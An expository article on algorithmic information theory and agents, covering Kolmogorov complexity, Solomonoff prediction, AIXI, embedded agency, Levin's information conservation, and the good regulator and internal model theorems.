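# Algorithmic information theory and the structure that agents share with their environments

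## Programs, simplicity and agents inside their worlds

Algorithmic information theory is a branch of mathematics and computer science that measures the information in a single object, such as a text or an image, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea independently in the 1960s, as Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) recount in *Algorithmic Information Theory*. Kolmogorov wanted to define how much information an individual object contains, while Solomonoff wanted a general method of prediction. The theory is relevant to the study of agents because of Solomonoff's part of it.

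In this literature, an agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as an animal, a person, a robot or a piece of software. Every real agent is also part of the universe it tries to predict, so we can ask how much structure it shares with its surroundings. Program length gives this question a fairly definite meaning. Several arguments conclude that an agent and its surroundings must share some structure, or at least that we should expect them to. These arguments are easy to confuse because they use the same few definitions.

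### Program length

Fix one general-purpose computer with unlimited memory and call it the reference machine, U. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes U print x and halt:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Numbers, images and tables of probabilities all have encodings as bits, so they have complexities too.

Hutter's brief guide to the field, *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2007), gives the example of a string that consists of "01" written 32 times. That description is already most of a program for the string. With more repetitions, the string can grow very long while its shortest program hardly grows, because n repetitions need a fixed piece of code plus about log2(n) bits to state n. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) gives the example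 011001011010110101, which has no obvious pattern. A program for this string probably can't be much shorter than one that contains the string itself.

There are 2^n strings of length n and fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n − k bits, so less than a fraction 2^−k of the strings have a program that saves more than k bits. For k = 10, that is under one string in a thousand. Most strings are therefore incompressible, and a long run of coin tosses will almost surely produce one. However, Grünwald and Vitányi show that any sound system of axioms can prove only finitely many strings incompressible. A compressible string can also look patternless, as the digits of π do, even though a short program can print as many of them as one likes.

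The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine also receives y as input. If x is y with every bit flipped, K(x|y) is tiny even when K(x) is large. If x and y come from separate coin tosses, K(x|y) is almost certainly about K(x). The difference K(x) − K(x|y) is, up to small corrections, the algorithmic mutual information I(x:y), the number of bits one saves by describing x and y together instead of separately.

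All of this depends on the choice of U, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal machines U and V, the complexities of x differ by at most a constant c that does not depend on x. The proof relies on translation between programming languages. If a LISP program that translates Java into LISP is placed in front of the shortest Java program for x, the combination prints x on a LISP machine. It is longer than the Java program by the size of the translator, however long x is. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reports that Kolmogorov supposed "reasonable" machines would disagree by hundreds of bits and not by tens of thousands, so that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would be practically unique. The theorem does not limit how large c can be, and for short strings c can be much larger than the complexity being measured.

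A worse practical defect of K is that no program computes it. Running every program shorter than x to see which ones print x does not work, because some never halt and no general procedure can tell these from the ones that are merely slow. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) cites this halting problem as the reason K is uncomputable. Grünwald and Vitányi derive a contradiction directly. Suppose some program did compute K. A short search program could then take a number m, go through the strings in order, and print the first one with complexity at least m. The search program needs a fixed amount of code plus about 2 log2(m) bits to specify m. For m equal to a million, that is roughly 40 bits plus the fixed code, yet by construction no program shorter than a million bits prints the string. However long the fixed code is, a large enough m produces the contradiction.

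One can approximate K(x) from above by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and keeping the shortest one found so far that prints x. The length of that program eventually falls to K(x), but there is no general way to tell when it has. The size of x after compression with an ordinary program such as gzip, plus the size of the decompressor, also gives an upper bound, and applied work relies on such bounds.

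### Prediction with every program at once

Solomonoff turned program length into a method of forecasting. Suppose that symbols arrive one at a time and the task is to give probabilities for the next. The method has four steps:

1. List every program for the reference machine.
2. Give a program of length l the weight 2^−l.
3. As each symbol arrives, strike out the programs whose output disagrees with it.
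4. Add up the weights of the surviving programs that print 0 next and of those that print 1 next, and predict in that proportion.

As a small example with invented lengths, suppose that "print 0 forever" takes 8 bits, "print 01 forever" takes 10, and "print 0101, then 1 forever" takes 14. Before any data arrive, "print 0 forever" has the largest weight. Observing 0101 eliminates it. Of the two remaining programs, "print 01 forever" has 2^4 = 16 times the weight of the other, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 16/17, about 94 per cent. If a 0 arrives, it eliminates the other program too. The real list of programs is infinite, and the halting problem prevents us from completing it, so the exact predictor is uncomputable, like K.

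The weight of a program of length l, 2^−l, is the probability that a sequence of fair coin tosses spells out that program. By convention, no valid program is the beginning of another, which keeps the weights of all halting programs from adding up to more than 1. The Solomonoff prior is the distribution of outputs that results when the reference machine is fed coin tosses in place of a program. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, connect this design to Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the data and to Occam's preference for the simplest.

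They also use an example that goes back to Laplace. A fair coin produces a hundred 1s in a row with probability 2^−100, about 10^−30, the same probability as any other string of that length. Anyone who saw such a string would still suspect a simple mechanism. The Solomonoff prior justifies this suspicion, because "print 1 a hundred times" is a short program, and random typing produces it far more often than once in 10^30 attempts.

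A string could in principle owe a high probability to a vast number of long programs and not to any short one. Leonid Levin's coding theorem of 1974 excludes this. Let m(x) be the total weight of all the programs that print x and halt. Then

−log2 m(x) = K(x) + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a quantity that stays below a fixed bound for every x. The total weight is thus 2^−K(x) up to a constant factor, and the shortest program accounts for a fixed share of it at least. For the version of the prior that predicts growing sequences, the agreement is slightly looser, with a correction of the order of the logarithm of the string's length. This theorem is the licence for saying that a simplicity prior gives each hypothesis a weight of "about 2 to the minus its complexity".

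Many useful hypotheses are probabilistic, such as those describing a biased coin or a noisy sensor. The method covers them if its hypotheses are all the probability distributions ν that a program can approximate from below, each with weight w(ν) = 2^−K(ν). Bayes' rule then replaces striking out hypotheses. A hypothesis loses weight relative to those that gave the observed symbol a higher probability, and it is eliminated only if it gave that symbol zero probability.

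### How much the predictor can lose

The main guarantee for this predictor has a proof of a few lines. Call the true process μ, its prior weight w(μ), and the whole weighted mixture ξ. The probability ξ(x) is a sum of non-negative terms, and one of those terms is w(μ)·μ(x). So for every sequence x,

ξ(x) ≥ w(μ)·μ(x),

and, after taking logarithms,

log(1/ξ(x)) − log(1/μ(x)) ≤ −log w(μ).

A forecaster's log loss is the logarithm of one over the probability it assigned to what happened. The loss is zero for a correct prediction made with certainty, one bit for even odds, and about ten bits for an event given a probability of one in a thousand. The left side of the inequality is the mixture's total log loss minus that of a forecaster who knew μ from the start. This difference never exceeds −log w(μ), however long the sequence runs. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*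 derives the bound in expectation and splits the excess into one term for each prediction.

Suppose the true hypothesis has a complexity of 100 bits. Its weight in the mixture is 2^−100, so the mixture's excess loss is at most 100 bits in total. If the hypothesis is deterministic, a forecaster who knows it has no loss, so the mixture's total loss is also at most 100 bits. Each time the mixture gives the actual next symbol a probability of one half or less, its loss grows by at least one bit, so this can happen at most 100 times. In a sequence of a million symbols, the mixture therefore favours the right symbol at least 999,900 times. Guessing at even odds throughout would give a loss of a million bits. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if the true hypothesis μ is probabilistic, the expected squared errors in the predicted probabilities add up to at most K(μ)·ln(2)/2 over an infinite sequence,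 which is about 35 when K(μ) is 100 bits.

This guarantee has limits. The bound grows in proportion to complexity. A hundred bits is the length of twelve or thirteen typed characters, but a truth that takes a megabyte to write down allows eight million bits of loss. The bound limits the total loss but not when errors occur, so a bad one can come late. Log loss is also the most favourable measure. *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction* treats other loss functions, for which the mixture's total loss can exceed the informed predictor's by terms that grow with the square root of the informed predictor's own loss. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, nonetheless hold that one can regard the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference as solved. This claim is defensible for an idealised observer who only watches, but an agent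 also acts.

### AIXI, and where it stands

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, joins the Solomonoff predictor to planning. At each step the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a percept e, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives its action probabilities after any history h of actions and percepts. The environment is everything that determines the percepts, including any other agents that happen to be around. A hypothesis ν about the environment supplies a probability ν(e | h, a) for each percept, and AIXI predicts with the weighted mixture of all such hypotheses:

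ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h)·ν(e | h, a)

It then follows the policy with the highest expected reward under this mixture, with later rewards discounted. Because knowing more can lead to better rewards later, the policy may include actions whose only purpose is to gain information.

The notation shows that the agent is outside the world. Each hypothesis ν on AIXI's list gives ν(e | h, a), the probability of a percept e given the history h and the action a. No hypothesis assigns a probability to the action itself, so none describes the process that chose it. AIXI therefore changes the weights on its hypotheses only when it receives a percept, not when it acts.

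Computability separates the two as well. Each environment on the list is one whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI itself lies beyond that class, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) note in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, and so does any environment that contains another AIXI. The agent can entertain every computable world, and it has no hypothesis for a world with something like itself in it. (Older papers sometimes describe AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown environment. They mean only that the two exchange signals.)

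### Being part of the world

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call agents like AIXI "dualistic" and describe what changes when an agent is part of its world. Their dualistic character, Alexei, plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses buttons, and can hold the whole game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Their embedded character, Emmy, is part of the real world she acts in.

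Emmy is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. She has no fixed input channels, because anything that can affect matter can affect her. She can change how she works, for better or worse. A world much larger than she is may also contain copies of her, or systems that behave much as she does, in which case it is unclear exactly what her decision controls.

She is also smaller than her world. Demski and Garrabrant infer that she cannot store an exact model of it, since the model would have to include both Emmy and the model itself. But an enormous object can have a short program, and programs can refer to their own code, so smallness alone doesn't prevent an agent from having a complete description of a lawful universe. The agent still lacks the means to run that description forward to find out what happens next. Either way, the hypotheses that a small agent can use will generally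 not include the true one. The loss bound still partly holds, because the mixture's log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in it, true or false, by at most −log of that hypothesis's weight. Other guarantees fail. The weights may oscillate forever, the probabilities may be badly calibrated, and the existing proofs that AIXI acts well don't apply, because they assume that the true hypothesis is in the mixture.

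Reasoning about oneself is also difficult. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to mapping a road that is still under construction, when the builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. Choosing between actions raises a similar difficulty. Suppose an agent can take either five dollars or ten, and knows itself well enough to be certain it will take the ten. The expected value of taking the five is then undefined, because it is conditional on an event of probability zero.

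Besides getting stuck, an agent that reasons by formal proof can choose the worse option. Suppose an agent searches for proofs about what each choice would yield. Offered a five or a ten, it might prove "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing". It would then take the five, which makes the statement true, because the agent never takes the ten and a conditional with a false premise counts as true in logic. By Löb's theorem, an agent built along these lines will find such a proof if it searches for long enough. The problem doesn't arise for AIXI, because nothing in its hypotheses refers to its own choice.

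Meulemans and colleagues put part of this picture into Bayesian form. They combine a policy and an environment into a single process, a universe, which generates both actions and percepts. A decoupled agent either has beliefs only about environments or has beliefs about its own policy that are independent of those about the environment. An embedded agent, in their formal sense, has beliefs about whole universes. It predicts its own actions along with its percepts, and its actions can change its beliefs about the rest of the world. The definition captures Emmy's need to reason about herself much better than it captures her limited size, since the theory's ideal agent still weighs every universe in an infinite class.

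### Three claims about shared structure

The statement that an agent and its environment share structure covers at least three claims, and each needs its own argument.

The common-origin claim is that one universe, with one set of laws and one past, produced both the agent and its surroundings. Meulemans and colleagues give the examples of organisms with genes in common and of AI systems that started from the same base model. For real agents, the common origin is hardly in dispute, but the step from a common source to common content needs an argument. If one coin is tossed two thousand times, and the agent gets the first thousand results and the environment gets the rest, the two strings come from the same source but almost certainly share almost no information.

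Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's theorem is usually summarized as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, a post that presents one part of Demski and Garrabrant's account, takes the theorem to be the underlying reason Emmy's size matters, because her actions will be suboptimal if her model does not match the world. Whatever the theorem turns out to prove, the regulation claim covers only agents that do well at something. It also applies regardless of an agent's origins. Alexei comes from outside his game and shares no history with it, but he still needs information about the game to win reliably.

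Before any observation, a Solomonoff prior over universes gives more weight to a universe whose agent and environment reuse the same code, because its program is shorter than one that must specify each from scratch. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior the mutual information between the agent's policy and its environment is always positive. Their theorem is about a weighting of possible universes, so applying it to the actual universe requires a further reason to think the weighting suits it. An agent could hold this prior in a universe where its policy and environment were unrelated, and it would have to learn that from experience. Conversely, an agent with decoupled beliefs could live among exact copies of itself and never treat its own choices as evidence about theirs.

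## How much information two parts of one universe share

In the coin example, one source supplied two strings that have nothing in common. A common origin leads to common content only under further conditions, and we can state them with algorithmic mutual information:

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y)

K(x,y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x and y so that they can be told apart. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, quote Kolmogorov's example of a novel and its translation. Suppose the shortest program for the novel is 3 million bits long, the shortest for the translation is 3.2 million, and the shortest for both together is 4 million (these numbers are invented). The two books then share 3 + 3.2 − 4 = 2.2 million bits.

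I(x:y) has a floor and a ceiling. A program for x followed by a program for y prints both, so K(x,y) is at most K(x) + K(y) plus a constant, and I(x:y) can't fall below zero by more than a constant. A program for the pair also needs only a fixed addition to print x alone or y alone. K(x,y) is therefore at least as large as the larger of K(x) and K(y), again up to a constant, which gives

I(x:y) ≤ min(K(x), K(y)) + c.

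A simple object can't share much information with anything. If 200 bits describe everything a thermostat does, its behaviour shares at most about 200 bits with the weather, however complicated the weather is.

The information that x gives about y should equal the information that y gives about x. Kolmogorov's definition of 1965 did not quite have this property, as Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a reissue of his article of 1984, recounts. It was K(y) − K(y|x), and by 1970 Kolmogorov, Levin and Zvonkin had shown that the two directions agree up to the logarithm of the complexities. For objects of a million bits that is about 20 bits, which is usually harmless but can exceed the mutual information itself when little is shared. The repair of 1974 supplies the program with x*, the shortest program for x, in place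 of x. Then

I(x:y) = K(y) − K(y|x*) = K(x) − K(x|y*),

up to a constant. The substitution matters because x* has length K(x), and no general program can compute that number from x.

### The relation to Shannon's measure

Claude Shannon's older theory of communication also defines a mutual information, I(X;Y). It measures how much knowing one random quantity reduces the average uncertainty about another, so it requires a probability distribution over possible pairs. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008) restates a theorem that, for a computable distribution P, the average of I(x:y) lies between I(X;Y) − K(P) and I(X;Y) + 2K(P), up to constants. If P takes 100 bits to describe and Shannon's measure is 10,000 bits, the algorithmic average is between about 9,900 and 10,200 bits.

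The two measures differ when the distribution itself is complex. If a distribution yields the pair (x, x) with certainty, where x is a particular incompressible string of a million bits, the Shannon mutual information is zero because there is no uncertainty to reduce, but the algorithmic mutual information is about a million bits. An agent and its surroundings are also a single pair, as far as anyone can tell. If their history is deterministic, their Shannon mutual information is zero unless someone specifies a distribution over other histories that might have occurred.

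The coding theorem gives another way to read the algorithmic quantity. Up to a constant,

I(x:y) = log2 [ m(x,y) / (m(x)·m(y)) ],

where m is the total weight of the programs that print something. The ratio compares the chance that one random program prints both objects with the chance that two separate random programs print one each. Levin accordingly treats I(x:y) as a measure of how badly the hypothesis of independent origins fits the pair, and the degree of functional similarity between a policy and an environment is a ratio of the same form.

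### What common laws guarantee

Suppose that a program computes the whole history of the universe, W. Let A be a description of an agent and E a description of its surroundings, both of them parts of W. An address for A, written a, is any data that tell a program where in W to find A and how much to read. Let e be an address for E. One way to print A and E is to run the shortest program for W, go to the two addresses, and copy out what is there. The shortest program for the pair is no longer than this one, so

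K(A,E) ≤ K(W) + K(a) + K(e) + c,

where c is the length of the fixed code that does the looking up. It follows that

I(A:E) ≥ K(A) + K(E) − K(W) − K(a) − K(e) − c.

The coin example gives a quick check of the lower bound. W is a record of 2,000 tosses, so K(W) is about 2,000 bits, while the addresses "first half" and "second half" take a few bits. K(A) and K(E) are about 1,000 bits each. The lower bound is therefore roughly zero, as it should be for independent tosses.

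The bound has a maximum of about K(W). A program can also print A alone from W and a, so K(A) is at most K(W) + K(a) plus a constant, and the same goes for E. If we put these maximum values into the bound, the addresses cancel and K(W) remains. Common laws therefore guarantee at most about K(W) shared bits, however large and complex the agent and its surroundings are.

Two cases with the same laws show how much depends on the addresses. All figures are in bits and omit the constant c.

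| | Short addresses | Long addresses |
|---|---|---|
| K(W) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| K(a) and K(e) | 300 each | 1,000,000 each |
| K(A) | 2,100 | 1,000,500 |
| K(E) | 2,200 | 1,000,500 |
| Upper limit on K(A,E) | 2,600 | 2,002,000 |
| Lower limit on I(A:E) | 1,700 | −1,000, so nothing |

With short addresses, the laws and the address of A total 2,300 bits, and A itself has a complexity of 2,100. Anyone who has A therefore needs only 200 more bits to recover both the laws and the address, so at most 200 bits of the laws can be missing from A. By the same reasoning, at most 100 bits of the laws are missing from E. Two people who have read 90 and 95 per cent of the same book must have at least 85 per cent of it in common. Likewise, A and E must share at least 85 per cent of the laws, or 1,700 bits.

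With long addresses, each part may lack up to 1,500 of the 2,000 bits of law. A and E could each reflect only a quarter of the laws, possibly different quarters. They may still share a great deal of information, but the argument from common laws is no reason to think so.

A 300-bit address is enough to single out one place among about 10^90. But a program can keep its laws short by leaving more of the information to the address. In the extreme case, a program of perhaps a few dozen bits prints every finite string in turn. Its output contains every agent and every environment, but the address of a typical string is about as long as the string itself. So the fact that a short program outputs everything is no evidence that any two things in its output share structure.

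Chance has a similar effect. If the laws leave some events to chance, then either the program for W records their outcomes, which makes K(W) enormous, or the program runs through all possible outcomes and the addresses specify which ones occurred. In the second case, the two addresses may overlap, and a joint address can list the common part once. We can then replace K(a) + K(e) with K(a,e), which raises the lower bound by I(a:e). If 990,000 of the million bits in each long address record the same past chance events, the lower bound rises from −1,000 to 989,000 bits, far above K(W).

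### Laws, history and contact

That correction separates two sources of shared information. A and E share laws because one set of rules produced both, and they share history to the extent that the same accidents shaped both. An agent can also acquire information about its surroundings through contact with them. When it senses, signals from the environment leave a trace in it. In natural selection, the environment removes some variants and keeps others, so the survivors' genes come to reflect it without any individual needing to sense anything. Action also puts information into the environment, as when an animal builds a nest.

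The total I(A:E) combines all of these. We can separate them with conditional mutual information, I(x:y|z), which is the number of bits saved by describing x and y together when z is already available. Janzing and Schölkopf apply it to the genomes of two people who are not relatives, which share a great deal of information because both people are human. Conditioning on a code h adapted to the human genome removes this common background, and whatever remains in I(x:y|h) suggests a closer relationship, so whether two things count as related depends on the background one assumes.

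Conditioning on a third string can also increase the information that two strings share. Let x and y be separate runs of coin tosses, and let z mark the places where they differ. Then x and y share almost nothing, but anyone who has z can work out y from x, so I(x:y|z) is as large as x.

We can apply the same method to the universe by taking its laws for granted. Given the shortest program for W, an address is enough to produce A, so

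I(A:E|W*) ≤ min(K(a), K(e)) + c.

In the case with short addresses, the agent and its surroundings share at most about 300 bits beyond the laws, even if the agent has spent years in a library. If the laws are deterministic, the library's contents are themselves only a few hundred bits beyond the laws, because anyone with unlimited computing power could derive them from the laws and a short address. Sensing adds much shared information by this measure only when the addresses are long, for instance because chance played a part. A real agent can't simulate the universe to find out what is in the books, so it has to read them. Kolmogorov complexity counts program length and ignores running time, so it is a poor guide here to what an agent has learned.

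The argument from common laws also applies to things that aren't agents, such as two stones. To single out agents we need a further condition, such as success at a task. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) states a result of that kind with the same mutual information. The amount shared also depends on how we describe the agent. Kolmogorov, quoted by Grünwald and Vitányi, remarked that a map carries a good deal of information about a region, while the fine structure of its paper and ink has nothing to do with the fine structure of the ground. An atom-by-atom description of an agent may well reflect more physics than a description of its policy does, but we usually care about the policy.

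### Why computation alone is not enough

An agent can also think. We might hope that enough calculation would tell it things about its surroundings that its senses never did. Levin's conservation law rules this out in one precise sense. For every computable function f there is a constant c, which depends on f, such that for all x and y

I(f(x):y) ≤ I(x:y) + c.

Levin published the first version in 1974, and his 1984 article has a short two-step proof. *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* (2019) returns to the 1974 version.

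1. Adding material z to x never reduces the information about y. To describe x, y and z together, we can begin with the shortest program for x and add what it takes to get y from it and what it takes to get z from it. So K(x,y,z) is at most K(x,y) + K(x,z) − K(x), up to a constant, and this rearranges to I((x,z):y) ≥ I(x:y).
2. Now let z be f(x). A fixed program turns x into the pair (x, f(x)), and another turns the pair back into x, so both have the same information about y. By the first step, f(x) on its own can't have more than the pair does.

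Random choice doesn't help either, except by luck. Levin compares the situation to an interrogation: "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!" If an agent draws z from some fixed distribution that a program can approximate from below, the probability that z adds k or more bits of information about y is at most a constant times 2^−k. For example, a random guess at a 20-bit password succeeds about once in a million attempts, and no other way of guessing at random can do much better.

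The constant in the law depends on f. If the program for f is very long and has an encyclopedia written into it, f(x) can contain a lot of information about the world that x lacked. The law still holds because the constant for that f is large. When we apply the law to an agent, we should therefore count the agent's software as part of x. Calculation by a short general-purpose program adds almost no information about the world.

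In the ordinary sense, people learn by thinking. An astronomer who knows the present positions of the planets and the laws of motion can calculate the date of an eclipse and be surprised by it. In Levin's sense, the astronomer already had that information, because a short program produces the date from what the astronomer knew. The law limits what an agent could work out with unlimited time. It applies to both sides, so neither processing x nor processing y can raise I(x:y). If no signals pass between an agent and its surroundings, the information they share has to come from their laws and their past.

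Levin also draws a physical conclusion, which he states as the Independence Postulate. Some strings can be defined mathematically but can't be produced by any short program, such as the list of all true statements of arithmetic with fewer than 10^10 symbols. Under the postulate, this list and the library of all mathematical publications share no more information than it takes to define the list and refer to the library. If Levin is right, no physical agent can have much information about such uncomputable objects, however it evolved or whatever it has read. The conservation law supports the postulate but doesn't prove it, because whether nature contains only computable and random processes is an empirical question.

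### Inferring a common past

Janzing and Schölkopf argue in the opposite direction, from shared information to a common past. They start from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two random quantities are correlated, then one causes the other or a third causes both. Testing for correlation requires many repetitions, yet people often infer a causal link from a single pair of objects. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) gives the example of two T-shirts from different companies with the same elaborate pattern. Nobody would believe that the designers came up with it separately.

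In the algorithmic version, if I(x:y) is significantly greater than zero, x and y have some kind of common past. Even identical strings can share little information. Suppose two people each write down the same 1,000 bits, and the bits are the binary digits of π. The information the strings share is at most min(K(x), K(y)), which is small because a short program prints the digits. Both people could easily have chosen them without colluding.

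Two strings can also share information without resembling each other. If a message is encrypted with a key much shorter than itself, the message and its encrypted form still share most of their information, because the key turns one into the other. But cryptographers believe that some ciphers produce output that no efficient test can tell from random bits. With such a cipher, nobody without the key would detect the shared information in practice.

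The principle rests on Janzing and Schölkopf's model of causation, which assumes that a short program computes each object from its direct causes and some additional input, and that these additional inputs share no information with each other. They then prove that, given its direct causes in compressed form, an object shares no information with anything other than its effects. For two objects with no causal connection, this means that I(x:y) is about zero. The whole argument depends on the independence of the inputs and mechanisms. Janzing and Schölkopf accept this independence as a first principle, and they point out that it would be circular to justify it by saying that similar mechanisms would themselves need a common cause.

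This assumption may not suit a universe with a short program. If one program of 2,000 bits generates everything, and the addresses are short, then no collection of parts can have many bits of independent input among them. The assumption is more plausible relative to the laws, with W* taken as given. Without that condition, we learn little from the principle about agents and their surroundings, because everything in one universe presumably has a common past anyway. The converse of the principle is also false, as the coin example shows. So when we find shared information, it is good evidence of a connection, but the principle doesn't show that there must be any shared information to find.

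### Starting from the agent: algorithmic idealism

The arguments above concern what two parts of a given universe have in common. In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2025) instead starts with the state of an agent and tries to derive the appearance of a universe around it.

Müller is motivated by a gap in physics. Some cosmological models predict that random fluctuations of matter will produce vast numbers of "Boltzmann brains", which briefly duplicate the state of an ordinary brain, false memories included. Physicists can estimate how many brains of each kind there are, but that doesn't settle what someone in that state should expect to see next, because counting copies gives an answer only with an extra rule, such as equal probability for every copy. The same problem arises if a person is scanned and copied many times. A physicalist can reply that once we know what happens to every copy,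 there is no further fact about what "you" will experience. Müller finds this unacceptable because the person will experience something, and the rest of his theory depends on this judgment.

He makes two postulates:

1. An agent at a given moment is fully characterised by its "self state", an abstract pattern of information. Where that pattern occurs in some outside world is no part of what the agent is.
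2. The next self state follows at random, with the chances that a universal method of induction would assign given the present one.

In the simplest version, the bit model, a self state is a finite string of bits, and each step adds one bit. The chance of each bit is the probability Solomonoff's predictor assigns to it. In Müller's theory these probabilities are the law of nature, whereas in Solomonoff's they are the beliefs of an observer who doesn't know the true process.

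The main result, which he calls inverse Solomonoff induction, is that for any computable process μ that generates bits, the chances that govern the agent converge to those of μ with probability at least 2^−K(μ). This follows from the mixture form of the predictor. Drawing bits from a weighted mixture is equivalent to picking one hypothesis with probability equal to its weight and letting it generate the bits. The probability of picking μ is about 2^−K(μ). If μ is picked, the mixture's predictions approach those of μ by Solomonoff's ordinary theorem.

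When this happens, the agent's experience unfolds as if a short program were producing it. Müller identifies that program's computation with what we call the external world. It starts in a simple state, develops by simple probabilistic laws, and contains many things besides the agent. A process μ of 100 bits has a chance of at least 2^−100, while the guaranteed minimum for one of 200 bits is only 2^−200, which suggests a preference for simple worlds. He adds that the agent's place in the world must be simple too, because a program for μ has to specify both. The lengths of the laws and the address are again added together, and here their sum determines the guaranteed minimum chance of μ.

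Müller compares two sets of chances for an agent, Bob, whom another agent, Alice, sees in her world. The second postulate assigns chances to what Bob's self state will become, and Alice's world assigns chances to what the body she calls Bob will do. The two sets nearly agree if Bob's state contains enough data about Alice's world for induction to recover its laws. Müller's example of such a state is a description of the Earth's surface in cubes a billionth of a metre wide. It would include fossils, libraries and photographs of the sky, from which a team with unlimited computing power could plausibly work out the relevant physics. On this theory, agents and their apparent worlds share structure almost by construction, because the world is whatever simple process best accounts for the agent's state.

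The argument assumes that a finite amount of classical information can completely describe an agent. It also assumes that the physical processes generating the agent's experience have computable probabilities, since otherwise the theorem showing that the theory agrees with physics doesn't apply. Even then, the agreement holds only in the long run, as data accumulate. I(A:E) has no direct role here either, because the postulates include nothing that corresponds to an environment separate from the agent.

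Müller replies to the charge of solipsism that every self state exists as a mathematical structure, so his theory has room for all possible minds. That may answer the charge as stated, but under this theory a shared world is only an approximate regularity that can fail. If Bob's state is too simple to determine Alice's world, the chances that apply to him differ from those she observes, and the Bob she sees is what Müller calls a "probabilistic changeling". He accepts this as counterintuitive but consistent. Because every state contains all the earlier ones, the bit model also doesn't allow forgetting, and Müller therefore regards it as preliminary.

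We can conclude from the theorem that a given simple world is favoured over a given complicated one, but this doesn't explain why our laws are as simple as they are. The theorem gives each computable process a minimum probability. There are many more complicated processes than simple ones, and a minimum for each doesn't show that the simple ones together are much more probable than the rest.

The theory is also hard to test. It is designed to agree with known physics in ordinary laboratory situations, so success there doesn't favour it over the usual view that the world comes first. Its distinctive predictions concern what a person would experience after being copied or simulated, and nobody else could check them. Müller's best hope for a test is that an improved version could predict genuinely quantum phenomena without having them built in. That would be ordinary evidence for the theory,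 but so far he has only sketched how one such phenomenon might arise.

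## Why a successful regulator should carry information about its world

The regulation claim, unlike the argument from common laws, applies only to things that succeed at a task. It goes back to the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who argued in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that acts on a system to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. If they are right, a regulator's success is enough to show that it contains some of the structure of the system it controls.

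### What Conant and Ashby proved

In Conant and Ashby's setting, a regulator responds to the state of a system with an action, which may be chosen at random. The state and the action together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if its outcomes have the lowest Shannon entropy that any regulator could achieve, so that they are as predictable as possible.

1. Suppose that in one particular state a regulator sometimes gets outcome A and sometimes outcome B, and that A is at least as common as B overall. If it always chose A in that state, the common outcome would become more common and the rarer one rarer, so the entropy would fall. A regulator with the lowest possible entropy therefore gets only one outcome in each state.
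2. Several actions may lead to that outcome, and choosing among them at random adds complexity without improving anything. If we discard the regulators that do this, each of the rest takes one fixed action in each state. Its action is a function of the system's state.

The "model" is the function that maps the state of the world to the regulator's action, and in some cases the name is accurate. Suppose that a room would be at 10, 20 or 30 degrees depending on the weather, and that the regulator can add 10 degrees, subtract 10 or do nothing. The only temperature it can produce in all three kinds of weather is 20 degrees. Doing so takes a different action in each, so anyone who sees the action can work out the weather.

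If we add a fourth action, "seal the room", which gives 20 degrees in any weather, a regulator that always seals the room is just as good. Its function assigns the same action to every state, so its behaviour contains no information about the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *General agents contain world models* and don't accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model.

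Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point to another gap, which they credit to blog posts by John Baez and John Wentworth. The original theorem covers only the good regulators that remain after the second step, so it doesn't establish its title's claim about "every" good regulator. Low entropy is also an odd standard of success, because a regulator that kept a greenhouse at a constant, lethal temperature would meet it. The function also relates actions only to the present state, so it need not involve any prediction of what the system will do next.

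### The internal model principle

In the mid-1970s Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a stricter theorem with a similar conclusion, the internal model principle of control theory. It concerns a system with three parts. The plant is the thing under control, such as a room with its heater. An outside source generates the target values, such as the setting on the dial, and the disturbances, such as the weather. The controller works from the error, the difference between the target and the plant's measured output.

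The theorem assumes that the plant and the source are linear and that their laws don't change over time. It also requires perfect regulation, which means that one fixed controller must make the error shrink to zero for every signal the source can generate and for all plants close to the intended one. As Ruffini summarises the result, the controller must then contain a copy of the source's dynamics.

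For constant signals, this copy is an integrator, a component that adds up past errors. Suppose holding a room near 20 degrees takes about 1 kilowatt of heating, and a controller without an integrator supplies half a kilowatt for each degree the room is too cold. The room settles about 2 degrees below the target, because the heater would be off at zero error. With an integrator, the heating keeps rising as long as the room is too cold, then stays at the level it has reached once the error is gone. An integrator with no input puts out a constant, just as the source does. For a disturbance that oscillates, the controller needs an oscillator of the same frequency.

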